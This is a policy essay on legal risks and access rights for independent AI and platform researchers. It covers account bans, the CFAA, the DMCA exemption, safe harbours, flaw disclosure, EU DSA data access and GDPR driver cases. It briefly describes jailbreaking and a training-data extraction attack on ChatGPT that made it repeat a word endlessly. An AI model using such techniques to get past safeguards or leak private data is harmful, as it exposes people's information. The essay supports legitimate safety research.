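A company can cut off a researcher's access without going to court. Researchers at New York University studied political advertising on Facebook through a project called the Ad Observatory. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. In October 2020, Facebook wrote to the researchers demanding that they stop collecting the data and delete what they had. They carried on, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts. This also cut off their access to tools they used for other research, including work on vaccine misinformation.

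Facebook said it had to protect people's privacy under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It objected that the extension gathered information about people who had not agreed to take part. The researchers replied that those people were advertisers. A senior FTC official then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook never sued the researchers and didn't need to, because closing their accounts disrupted much of their work.

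AI developers have even more control than social networks, because most chatbots require an account and their answers are not public. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts over public-interest research. Midjourney, the image-generator company, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, who had shown that its generator could reproduce scenes from films. The lost subscriptions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and the company's bans also covered credit cards and email addresses.

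Southen co-wrote the paper, and most of the other cases are anonymous. The evidence comes from informal discussions among people who do this research, so it can't show how common suspensions are. It also leaves out researchers who gave up before they started. Longpre and colleagues add that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Still, a researcher who depends on an account for other projects could lose it over one risky test. Many prefer models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama, because nobody can suspend a copy on the researcher's own computer. This skews research towards the models that are easiest to test, which may not be the most widely used.

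### Contract and computer-crime law

Anyone who opens an account agrees to the terms of service, and in 2024 the terms of most leading AI companies prohibited much of what safety testers do. Testers often use jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that it gets past the model's safeguards. A company could sue a researcher for breach of contract, but it would usually struggle to prove that a few hundred unusual prompts had cost it much money. The threat of a lawsuit can still deter researchers, because they may have to pay a lawyer to find out whether the claim would succeed. Midjourney warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright at its expense, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

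Researchers have more to fear from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) because violating it can lead to prison as well as civil claims. It forbids people to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed their authorized access. For years, prosecutors and companies could argue that anyone who broke a website's terms had exceeded their access.

The Supreme Court rejected much of that argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA because he was entitled to use the database, even though his department forbade him to use it for that purpose. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders.

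By this reasoning, a researcher who types strange questions into a chatbot through a valid account has passed through an open gate. But the Court expressly declined to decide whether a contract can close a gate or only a technical barrier can. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban faces more legal risk. In a 2016 case between Facebook and the company Power Ventures, a federal appeals court held that continuing to use a site after its owner has expressly withdrawn permission can violate the CFAA.

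In May 2022, the Justice Department reduced the risk of prosecution by telling federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as testing for a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make systems safer. The department also said that creating fictional accounts on hiring websites is not enough by itself to justify federal charges, which should reassure a researcher who plans to send invented applications to the supermarket.

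But the policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent companies from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. It also covers only research into "security" flaws, which clearly include a hidden way to read other people's files but probably not a tendency to mark down older applicants. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

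Narrowing the CFAA does not make uninvited testing safe, because a researcher who complies with the act can still be held liable for breaking a company's terms of service. The data company hiQ persuaded an appeals court that copying public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the act. LinkedIn then won a ruling that hiQ had broken its terms, and in 2022 hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. A university study would do far less commercial damage than hiQ did, but it could face the same kind of claim.

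### Copyright and the refused exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Much of the software behind a chatbot is probably copyrighted, so researchers feared that a court might treat a jailbreak as a violation.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from the DMCA's anti-hacking rule on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Security research already had an exemption. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one covering research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, a coalition called the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics asked the Copyright Office to extend the proposed exemption to research into other harmful outputs. The Commerce Department's NTIA supported an AI exemption, according to Law360's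 *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Opponents included the organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which objected that the exemption might cover any disc player containing AI.

The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the proposed exemption from section 1201, and the Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives the reasons. Perlmutter agreed that the research was valuable and thought it probably did not infringe copyright. But the evidence showed that the obstacles to researchers were terms of service and the companies' power to enforce them by closing accounts. An exemption would have left both in place. She suggested that Congress might wish to act.

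The refusal helped researchers in one respect. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office made clear that common techniques, including jailbreak prompts and opening new accounts after a ban, do not by themselves violate section 1201. A court would give this interpretation weight but could reject it, whereas an exemption would have had the force of law. The interpretation also does not cover the CFAA, under which opening a new account after a ban remains risky.

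The next round is under way. In October 2026, the Register announced plans to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, so the exemption for security research should survive until 2030. The Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, and supporters have until 7 December to file evidence, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Any new exemptions would begin in October 2027. Companies still try to use section 1201 against people who collect data automatically. In July 2026, a judge dismissed Google's claim against SerpApi, which copies Google's search results, but allowed Google to refile it, as Techdirt reported.

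### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

If contracts are the main obstacle, the companies that write them can remove it. Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to make two separate promises to researchers who act in good faith.

The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue. The company would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, give up any claim under section 1201, and waive the parts of its terms that forbid the testing. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would say publicly that the work was done in good faith.

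The technical safe harbour is a company's promise to make all reasonable efforts to leave researchers' accounts open, and to restore any it closes by mistake. Longpre and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A university or nonprofit could approve researchers in advance and give them access through its own account, taking responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, the company could suspend accounts as it does now but offer a transparent appeal, preferably with an independent reviewer.

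A company could easily promise not to sue researchers without also promising to keep their accounts open. A developer that never intended to sue gives up very little by making the first promise. Keeping accounts open is harder, because someone has to distinguish a researcher from a criminal who is asking the same questions. Yet the Facebook case and the Copyright Office's findings both suggest that account loss is the more practical threat, so the promise about accounts is probably more useful to researchers.

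In return, the researcher would test only the systems the company has opened to testing, avoid harming users, and report flaws promptly. The protection would cover conventional security holes as well as any behaviour the company's usage policy forbids, including biased or abusive output.

A company can waive only its own legal claims, so it cannot give a researcher permission to commit a crime. Creating some kinds of sexual images, for example, is a crime even when a researcher does it to test a model. Longpre and colleagues want governments to address such cases through legislation or published prosecution policies.

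### Where to send a flaw

Researchers who are safe from lawsuits still have to report the flaws they find. The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by 34 authors, proposes a reporting system for general-purpose AI. Longpre and Appel explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers now either keep quiet or tell only one developer, although the same flaw often affects several models.

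The proposal begins with a standard report form that records the system, the time of the test, how to reproduce the flaw and which policy it violates. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, the report should also include how often the bad output appears. A developer learns much less from one screenshot of an insulting answer than from a finding that the model gave such answers to 30 of 1,000 similar prompts.

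Developers would set up disclosure programmes to receive these reports, with clear rules for testers and a way to report anonymously. Many developers now offer only an email address. They would also pay rewards for finding safety and fairness flaws, whereas most existing programmes pay only for security flaws.

Finally, a Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who needs it. If a résumé screener runs on another company's language model, the fault might lie in the model, in the screener's instructions or in the settings chosen by the supermarket that uses it. The researcher can't tell which, and probably doesn't know what other products use the same model. The centre would find the affected companies and decide how long to keep a dangerous flaw secret while they fix it.

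People from Google, Microsoft and HackerOne helped write the proposal, which suggests that parts of the industry find it workable, though their involvement doesn't commit their employers to anything. The proposal's weakness is that a developer could ignore even a perfect report. The paper also urges governments buying software to prefer AI systems that outsiders have evaluated, as Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute explains. This would give developers that sell to governments a commercial reason to cooperate.

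### HackerOne's framework and company policies

In January 2026, HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text based on part of the safe-harbour idea. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. According to HackerOne (2026), they also agree to support researchers whom third parties sue. The text accompanies a 2022 framework for conventional security research.

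Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance, a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and it can't withdraw protection afterwards because it dislikes the result. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice in the field. The guidance doesn't name a judge or arbitrator, so an unresolved dispute could still end up in court. HackerOne's announced commitments also don't include a promise to keep accounts open, although waiving the terms removes the usual reason for closing one.

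It is unclear who has adopted the AI framework. HackerOne lists well-known customers in its announcement, including Anthropic, General Motors and the US Department of Defense, but doesn't say that any of them has adopted it. Researchers have to check each programme for a badge showing that it has. The older framework is now on by default for new programmes, while companies have to opt in to the AI version. In May 2026, pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) counted the older framework in only 171 of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account. The data behind that count are unpublished, so it is only a rough guide.

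The framework also applies only to systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If the developer of the screening program adopted the framework, a researcher could test the developer's own copy, but the supermarket could still object to receiving 840 invented applications through its website. A researcher would need permission from both companies to be fully covered.

Developers' own policies are uneven. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found its scope ambiguous. OpenAI also commissions outside testers through its own network, but this helps only the people it selects. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it when HackerOne's framework appeared, protects people who look for reportable vulnerabilities and do only what is needed to prove that one exists.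 That suits security research better than studies of bias, which may need thousands of queries. IBM (2025) likewise limits its safe harbour to research into a "security flaw or vulnerability".

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. HackerOne's ready-made framework can help companies improve their protections, but it applies only to companies that adopt it.

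### Hard cases

All these promises depend on "good faith", which is easy to recognise when a professor quietly reports a bug and waits for a fix. Disputes are more likely when a researcher publishes early, comes across private data or works for a competitor.

Security researchers usually give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and Longpre and colleagues adopt this custom. Anthropic says in its policy that it supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them to coordinate the timing. The delay makes sense for a prompt that gets a model to help with a cyberattack, because publication would help attackers at once. It makes much less sense for a finding that a hiring program marks down older applicants. Nobody can use that finding to hurt anyone, and an employer using the program may fill all its open posts during the 90 days. A good rule would tie the delay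 to the harm that publication could do. It would also set a final date, since a developer may never be able to fix some flaws in a language model.

The 2024 proposal copies the ordinary security rule on personal data. Researchers must not deliberately access other people's data, and if they find some by accident, they must stop, report it and delete every copy. This works well for a leaking database but badly for research on whether a model has memorised private information. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it reproduce its training text, including real people's contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 passages with about $200 of queries. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

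The researchers were careful, but they were deliberately looking for memorised text and had to keep it long enough to check that it was genuine. A strict reading of the proposed rule might therefore exclude one of the most useful studies of privacy in language models. A better rule would let researchers collect only what they need to prove the point, provided they store it securely, black out names before publication and delete the rest.

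A competitor posing as a researcher is harder to deal with. A rival software company could call itself a research group, send the screening program a million résumés and use the scores to train an imitation. University affiliation is a poor test of honesty, since academics also start companies and a competitor might find real age discrimination. Under the safe-harbour proposal, protection depends on conduct instead. Sending 840 matched applications and reporting the results to the developer looks like an audit, while sending a million varied queries and reporting nothing looks like copying. The Justice Department's definition also helps, because it depends on whether the tester used the results mainly to improve safety. A rival that published a real flaw and also advertised its own product would be a borderline case. I would protect its testing, but not any use of the scores to build a competing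 product.

### Cover for misuse

Developers worry that safe harbours will give criminals an excuse. Someone caught using a model to make malware or abusive images could claim to be testing its safeguards. The developer may not be able to tell whether that is true, because a researcher's prompts may look exactly like a criminal's.

Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would be decided afterwards, based on what the person did. Someone who broke the law, or found a flaw and never reported it, would not be protected. They also point out that the present rules deter careful researchers, who obey terms of service, but not criminals, who ignore them.

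This is a good answer for lawsuits, because a court can examine the evidence afterwards and a criminal gains nothing by falsely claiming to do research. It is less convincing for account suspensions, because if a developer leaves a suspicious account open while it investigates, a criminal may have the malware before the investigation ends. The developer therefore needs to be able to suspend an account quickly, as long as a researcher can appeal and get it back within days.

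Approval in advance avoids the delay and is probably better for tests involving weapons or cyberattacks, where a single wrong answer could do great harm. But it brings back some of the selection that uninvited testing is supposed to avoid. Longpre and colleagues warn that companies might accept only a few partner institutions or leave out their critics. They suggest starting with a network of universities and nonprofits chosen with help from the National AI Research Resource, a US government programme that shares computing power with researchers. Researchers studying bias or false answers shouldn't need approval first, because the danger of misuse is small.

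## Researchers' right to obtain data

A researcher with permission to test a chatbot can send it 1,000 messages from invented people who say they feel suicidal, and count the dangerous replies. If 20 replies are dangerous, the chatbot fails on 2% of those messages. But the researcher doesn't know how many real people got a dangerous reply last month, because real users may talk for hours before they mention despair, and outsiders can't tell how many of them do.

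Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos each user sees next, raise the same difficulty. Researchers can use test accounts to show that a recommender offers more dieting videos to someone who has watched one, but not to find out which teenagers watched such videos every night for months.

Only the company has the records needed to answer these questions. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users then, so this meant over a million people a week. Outsiders could not have calculated the 0.15% figure themselves, and they could not check it.

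Researchers need a right to obtain a company's data, because a safe harbour wouldn't make the company share it. The most developed such right is in Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. It applies only to the very large platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated, which must also undergo yearly audits.

### Public data and internal records

Article 40 contains two rights. The one in Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts and their like counts. Researchers apply directly to the company. They need this right because studying a million posts requires automated collection, which companies often block or charge for.

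Article 40(4) covers records that the company does not publish, such as what its recommender showed each user or the results of experiments with new features. A regulator must approve both the researcher and the project before the company has to provide these records. The right took full effect in October 2025, about two years after the right to public data.

Suppose a psychologist at an Austrian university wants to know whether a video platform recommends more self-harm videos to teenagers who have already watched some. She needs viewing histories and a record of what the platform recommended. Under Article 40 and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which fills in the procedure, her request would go roughly as follows:

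1. She links her question to a systemic risk. The Act's list includes illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children, so her project qualifies easily.
2. She shows that she meets the conditions for a vetted researcher. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, be able to protect the data, and ask for no more than the project needs. She must also promise to publish her results free of charge.
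3. She applies through an EU website. Every member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator that administers the Act there. Austria's can give an initial opinion, but the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision.
4. That coordinator has 80 working days to decide. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and how she will get access.
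5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator has another 15 days to decide.
6. The platform provides the data. For records this sensitive, she would probably work in a secure processing environment, a closed computer system where she can analyse the records but can't take copies away.

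The coordinator considers users' privacy when vetting the application, and the platform cannot use it as a separate ground to ask for changes. This is sensible, because a platform with something to hide could otherwise use privacy as an excuse.

The psychologist also has to know which records exist. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, finds the catalogues underdeveloped and superficial. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a talk in which she advised researchers to imagine what a platform must record for its own purposes. She also pointed out that researchers who want to compare several platforms must apply separately for each.

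The affiliation rule excludes unaffiliated researchers and most journalists. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells applicants to check first whether public data would be enough.

### Forty-nine applications

Coordinators had received 49 applications for internal records by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and some AI features. At about the same time, a Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). In mid-September, nearly eleven months after the procedure opened, Weller said that coordinators still hadn't approved any applications.

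One apparent exception is the Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, which *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says is already using vetted access to study Google. But AlgorithmWatch itself describes only a request for access, so Weller's account is probably right.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) published *If at first you don’t succeed*, an account of their own rejected application, to help later applicants.

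A new procedure was likely to start slowly, particularly since one regulator has so much of the work. Ireland was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated by September 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). But 80 working days is only about four months. Weller explained that coordinators send researchers several rounds of questions before considering approval. Delay matters more for AI than for most subjects, because a company may have replaced the model before the researcher sees any data about it.

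### The fine on X

The right to public data has a longer record, and the Commission has enforced it. On 5 December 2025, it fined the social network X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. Of this, €40 million was for obstructing researchers, and the rest was for X's misleading blue checkmarks and its poor archive of advertisements.

*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) details the Commission's reasoning, which a US congressional committee published in January 2026. For five months after the right took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024, it accepted 4.7% of applications. X told the Commission that three employees worked on requests part-time. Anyone who paid $5,000 a month could get access equivalent to what X offered researchers.

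The Commission decided that access to public data must be free, and that X could not reject people because they lived outside the EU or had no university post. It also rejected X's narrow view of what research is relevant. A study of election posts worldwide can qualify if it helps explain risks to elections in the EU.

The Commission held that X can't use its terms of service to forbid qualified researchers from scraping (automatically copying) public data from its web pages. This is the most useful part of the decision for researchers who test systems uninvited. They don't need to ask permission first, although X may block a scraper until the researcher proves that they qualify. The decision gives researchers in the EU part of the legal protection that American researchers have been asking companies to promise.

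That protection could still disappear, because in February 2026 X and its owner, Elon Musk, asked the EU's General Court to overturn the decision. X had until mid-April to produce a plan for improvement. X calls the case the first legal challenge to a fine under the Act, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*.

The Commission also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok in October 2025. It suspected both of imposing burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Meta denied breaking the law, as RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules* reported. TikTok replied that loosening its safeguards would bring the Act into conflict with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

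Meta has since settled another part of its case by making binding commitments on how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, which the European Commission announced on 30 November (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, 2026). The commitments don't cover researchers' data, so the finding on that issue appears to be unresolved.

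Approval rates alone are a poor measure of compliance. Bruns reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications for public data and TikTok approved about three quarters, yet the Commission found fault with both. An approved researcher may still receive too little data or data with gaps.

### Recommenders, search engines and chatbots

Article 40 covers an AI system only if it is part of a designated service. A large platform's recommender is the clearest case, because the Act expressly requires platforms to assess the risks their recommenders create. The psychologist's request is therefore well within the law.

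An AI feature inside a designated search engine is nearly as clear a case. Google's AI Overviews place an AI-generated answer above the usual links. AlgorithmWatch wants data on how they affect traffic to other websites, because news organisations depend on that traffic and the Act lists media pluralism among the interests at risk. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* cites a summary that said Olaf Scholz was still the German chancellor. Outsiders can collect such mistakes by hand, but only Google has data on how many people read the answer without clicking a link.

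Standalone chatbots fit the Act less well because it has no category for them. The European Commission nonetheless designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. Its *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that can search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, including those in Article 40. Ireland's coordinator will handle requests for ChatGPT's data.

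It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it as covering the part that retrieves information but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the question is still open. The designation is based on the 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, and many conversations involve no search. But the Act also requires companies to assess "related systems", and the chat function may be one. It is also hard to study a search engine that writes its answers with a language model without studying the model.

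The right to public data may give researchers little data from a chatbot, because each answer normally appears to one person. A researcher could argue that chatbot answers are publicly accessible because anyone can get one by typing a question. Nobody has yet tested this argument, but if regulators accepted it, OpenAI could no longer use its terms to forbid qualified researchers to send automated questions.

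ChatGPT was the only standalone chatbot among the 28 services designated by the end of August. A rival with 40 million monthly users in the EU would fall below the Act's threshold of 45 million, so its provider would have no duty to researchers under Article 40. The developer of the supermarket's hiring program has no such duty either.

### Voluntary data

AI companies already run programmes for researchers, but these mostly provide free use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic both give approved researchers credits to pay for queries. The credits make testing cheaper but don't give researchers any information about other users.

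Companies reveal more when they study their own logs. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI staff and outside economists, used software to classify more than a million conversations without any person reading them. It found that most use was unrelated to work. Anthropic's similar system, Clio, uses its model Claude to group conversations by subject and hide groups too small to keep the people in them anonymous.

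These studies are valuable and fairly careful about privacy. But the company chooses the question, and outsiders can't apply a different definition to the same conversations. For example, a company can publish how often people ask for help with cooking without ever counting how often the answers are dangerous.

Some researchers collect conversations themselves instead of getting them from the companies. WildChat, a public collection released in 2024, gathered about a million by offering free access to ChatGPT through its own website to people who agreed to share their conversations. Anyone can check the work, but people who accept such an offer probably differ from ordinary users. For example, someone in a crisis is unlikely to choose a website that publishes what they type.

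Data that a company supplies in good faith can still be wrong. In 2021, Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to academics left out about half of its American users. An Italian researcher noticed the error by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published separately. Article 40 doesn't prevent such mistakes, but a regulator can demand a correction, whereas researchers in a voluntary programme can only ask for one.

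### Britain and the United States

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers require online services to share information for research into online safety. This could create a right like Article 40, but researchers can't use it until ministers write the detailed rules. A taskforce of academics published its advice in September 2026 and found that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

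The need has grown because companies have withdrawn older tools. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, which tracked popular posts, a year later. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, adds that governments are imposing new protections for teenagers without an independent way to check whether they work. She led the writing of the taskforce's report, so she has an interest in its success, but her point is good. The taskforce concentrated on social media, but ministers could apply the same rules to chatbots that search the web, which the regulator Ofcom already treats as search services.

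In the United States, the best-known proposal is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators from both parties first put forward in 2021. The National Science Foundation would approve research projects, and the Federal Trade Commission would make platforms provide the data. Congress has not passed it. The bill was written for services where users see each other's posts, so it would do little for research on private conversations with a chatbot.

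California has a narrower rule for companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. From July 2027, their operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the figures. Reporting these figures takes little effort and exposes no one's conversations. But an operator whose chatbot never recognises a crisis would also report a low number, which could be mistaken for a sign of safety.

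American lawmakers also have to consider the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. In 2024, an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate certain kinds of content. A law requiring companies to share data confidentially with vetted researchers might be more likely to survive a court challenge than one requiring public statements on disputed subjects, though no court has decided that.

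### Reading other people's conversations

Suppose a university group asks OpenAI for chat logs in order to find out how often ChatGPT responds badly to people who are planning suicide. OpenAI reported in 2025 that an updated model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm, so the group might expect a failure rate of around 10% in real use. To measure a rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, it needs this many relevant conversations:

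n = 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.96 / 0.03)² ≈ 384

If only 0.15% of weekly users have such a conversation, the group would have to search a week of chats from about 256,000 people to find 384 who had one. Nearly all of those people would be irrelevant to the study, and their chats might include medical questions, legal troubles and complaints about their spouses.

Removing users' names would not be enough to protect their privacy. In 2006, the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches with users' names replaced by numbers, and reporters soon identified a 62-year-old widow in Georgia from her searches. A conversation with a chatbot usually reveals much more than a search does.

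OpenAI could select the 384 conversations itself, which would keep everyone else's chats private. But the study would then depend on OpenAI's idea of what a suicidal user sounds like. If its software missed people who express despair indirectly, ChatGPT probably missed them too, and the sample would leave out the worst failures.

It would be better for the group to run its own detection software on all 256,000 users' chats inside a secure environment. The researchers would read only the chats the software flagged and a few hundred it almost flagged, to check what it was missing. Software would remove names and places first, and only totals would leave the environment. The study would still miss any chats that users had deleted, perhaps out of shame.

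On those terms, the coordinator should approve the request. It is intrusive, because strangers would read what several hundred people wrote at one of the worst moments of their lives, and those people never agreed to it. Asking for their consent would be kinder in principle, but it could distress them, and those who refused might be the ones ChatGPT had served worst. The reason to approve it anyway is that more than a million people a week have such conversations, and their safety now depends on a company's assessment of its own product.

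In January 2026, a federal judge in New York upheld an order that OpenAI give 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, to the *New York Times* and other publishers suing it over copyright. A request to read a few hundred conversations in a closed system is much smaller, and its purpose is more urgent.

OpenAI could still argue that the request falls outside Article 40, because most people in despair aren't searching the web. The group could limit its study to conversations in which ChatGPT ran a search, but it would then miss many of the people it most wanted to study.

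## Workers' rights to examine systems that manage them

In Europe, a cashier who wants to know why a program cut her hours may be able to learn things that an outside researcher can't, because the program uses her personal data and her employer has legal duties towards her and often towards her union. She can't, however, use the rights that Article 40 gives researchers.

The OECD defines algorithmic management as software, including AI, that partly or fully automates the assigning, monitoring and evaluation of work, according to MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026). In a ride-hailing company, such software matches drivers with passengers, sets the pay for each trip, averages passengers' ratings and suspends accounts that it links to fraud. In a shop or warehouse, it may draw up the rota, count the items each worker scans and recommend a warning for the slowest.

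Ordinary employers now use these systems too. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) cite an October survey in which 42% of small and mid-sized EU companies used AI or algorithmic management.

### Four rights

Suppose the supermarket chain uses a second program to schedule its 2,000 cashiers. The program scores them on speed, punctuality and willingness to work late, and gives more hours to those with higher scores. One cashier's hours fall from 30 a week to 18. The law could give her and her colleagues four rights, each stronger than the one before:

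1. to be told that the program exists and what it decides
2. to receive their own data and an explanation of decisions about them
3. to have their representatives consulted about the program, with an expert to help
4. to have their representatives block the program or renegotiate its terms

If a chain only has to tell a worker about the program that sets her hours, she learns that software cut her hours but not why. If she can also see her own data, she might discover that the software marked her late on six days when the clocking-in machine was broken, and have the record corrected.

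But her own file can't show whether the program treats a whole group badly. Suppose 300 cashiers refuse Sunday shifts, mostly because they have young children, and have lost an average of seven hours a week, while the others have lost one. The chain could truthfully tell each of the 300 that limited availability lowered her score, and none of them would see the pattern. Representatives with figures for all 2,000 cashiers could see it, and an expert could help them find the setting responsible. The chain could still refuse to change that setting unless the representatives also had the power to block the program.

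### What the Uber and Ola drivers won

Workers, like anyone else, can use Article 15 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, to demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The organisation must normally provide it within a month. For certain automated decisions, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal effects on a person or affect them about as seriously. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

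In 2020, a group of drivers, mostly from Britain, began testing both articles in court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European base, with support from the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases on 4 April 2023. The driver numbers come from TaxiPoint, a trade publication.

| Case | Drivers | What they wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, access to data | 6 | How Uber matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated ratings |
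| Uber, closed accounts | 4 | Why Uber had accused them of fraud and shut them out |
| Ola, access to data | 3 | How Ola calculated a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile, and allocated journeys |

Uber argued that Article 22 did not apply to the closed accounts because a team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. But nobody had spoken to the drivers, and the court found that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than symbolic, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber also failed to show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. Three of the four drivers won on this point. If the court had accepted Uber's argument, any employer could avoid Article 22 by having someone approve automated decisions without examining them.

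The court granted most of the requests for information. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch legal commentary, the companies had to disclose the factors behind their decisions and the approximate weight of each, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. They could withhold some details as trade secrets, but they could not refuse all disclosure on that ground. WageIndicator notes that, in the data access cases, the court also ruled that a PDF was not good enough where drivers were entitled to machine-readable data. A driver can load a spreadsheet of 5,000 trips into a program but can do very little with the same records in a PDF.

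The court limited the right to an explanation to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Metikoš thinks this is too narrow because an algorithm can be decisive even when a person approves its result. He notes that Austria's regulator had taken a broader view in 2020.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice partly answered this criticism in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender who receives the score relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 very likely covers hiring at a supermarket where recruiters never open applications that score below 70, even though people choose among the rest.

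### What the drivers received

Six months after the appeal ruling, Uber had still not given a proper explanation to two of the drivers whose accounts it had closed. In October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber had not complied with the order and owed them €584,000, or 146 days at €4,000 a day. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* says that Uber had sent only more information about the human review that the appeal court had already dismissed. The judge wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model.

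ADCU supported the drivers, so its account is partisan. But Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions, also reports the finding against Uber. However, the court found that Uber had sufficiently explained its decision about a third driver, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*.

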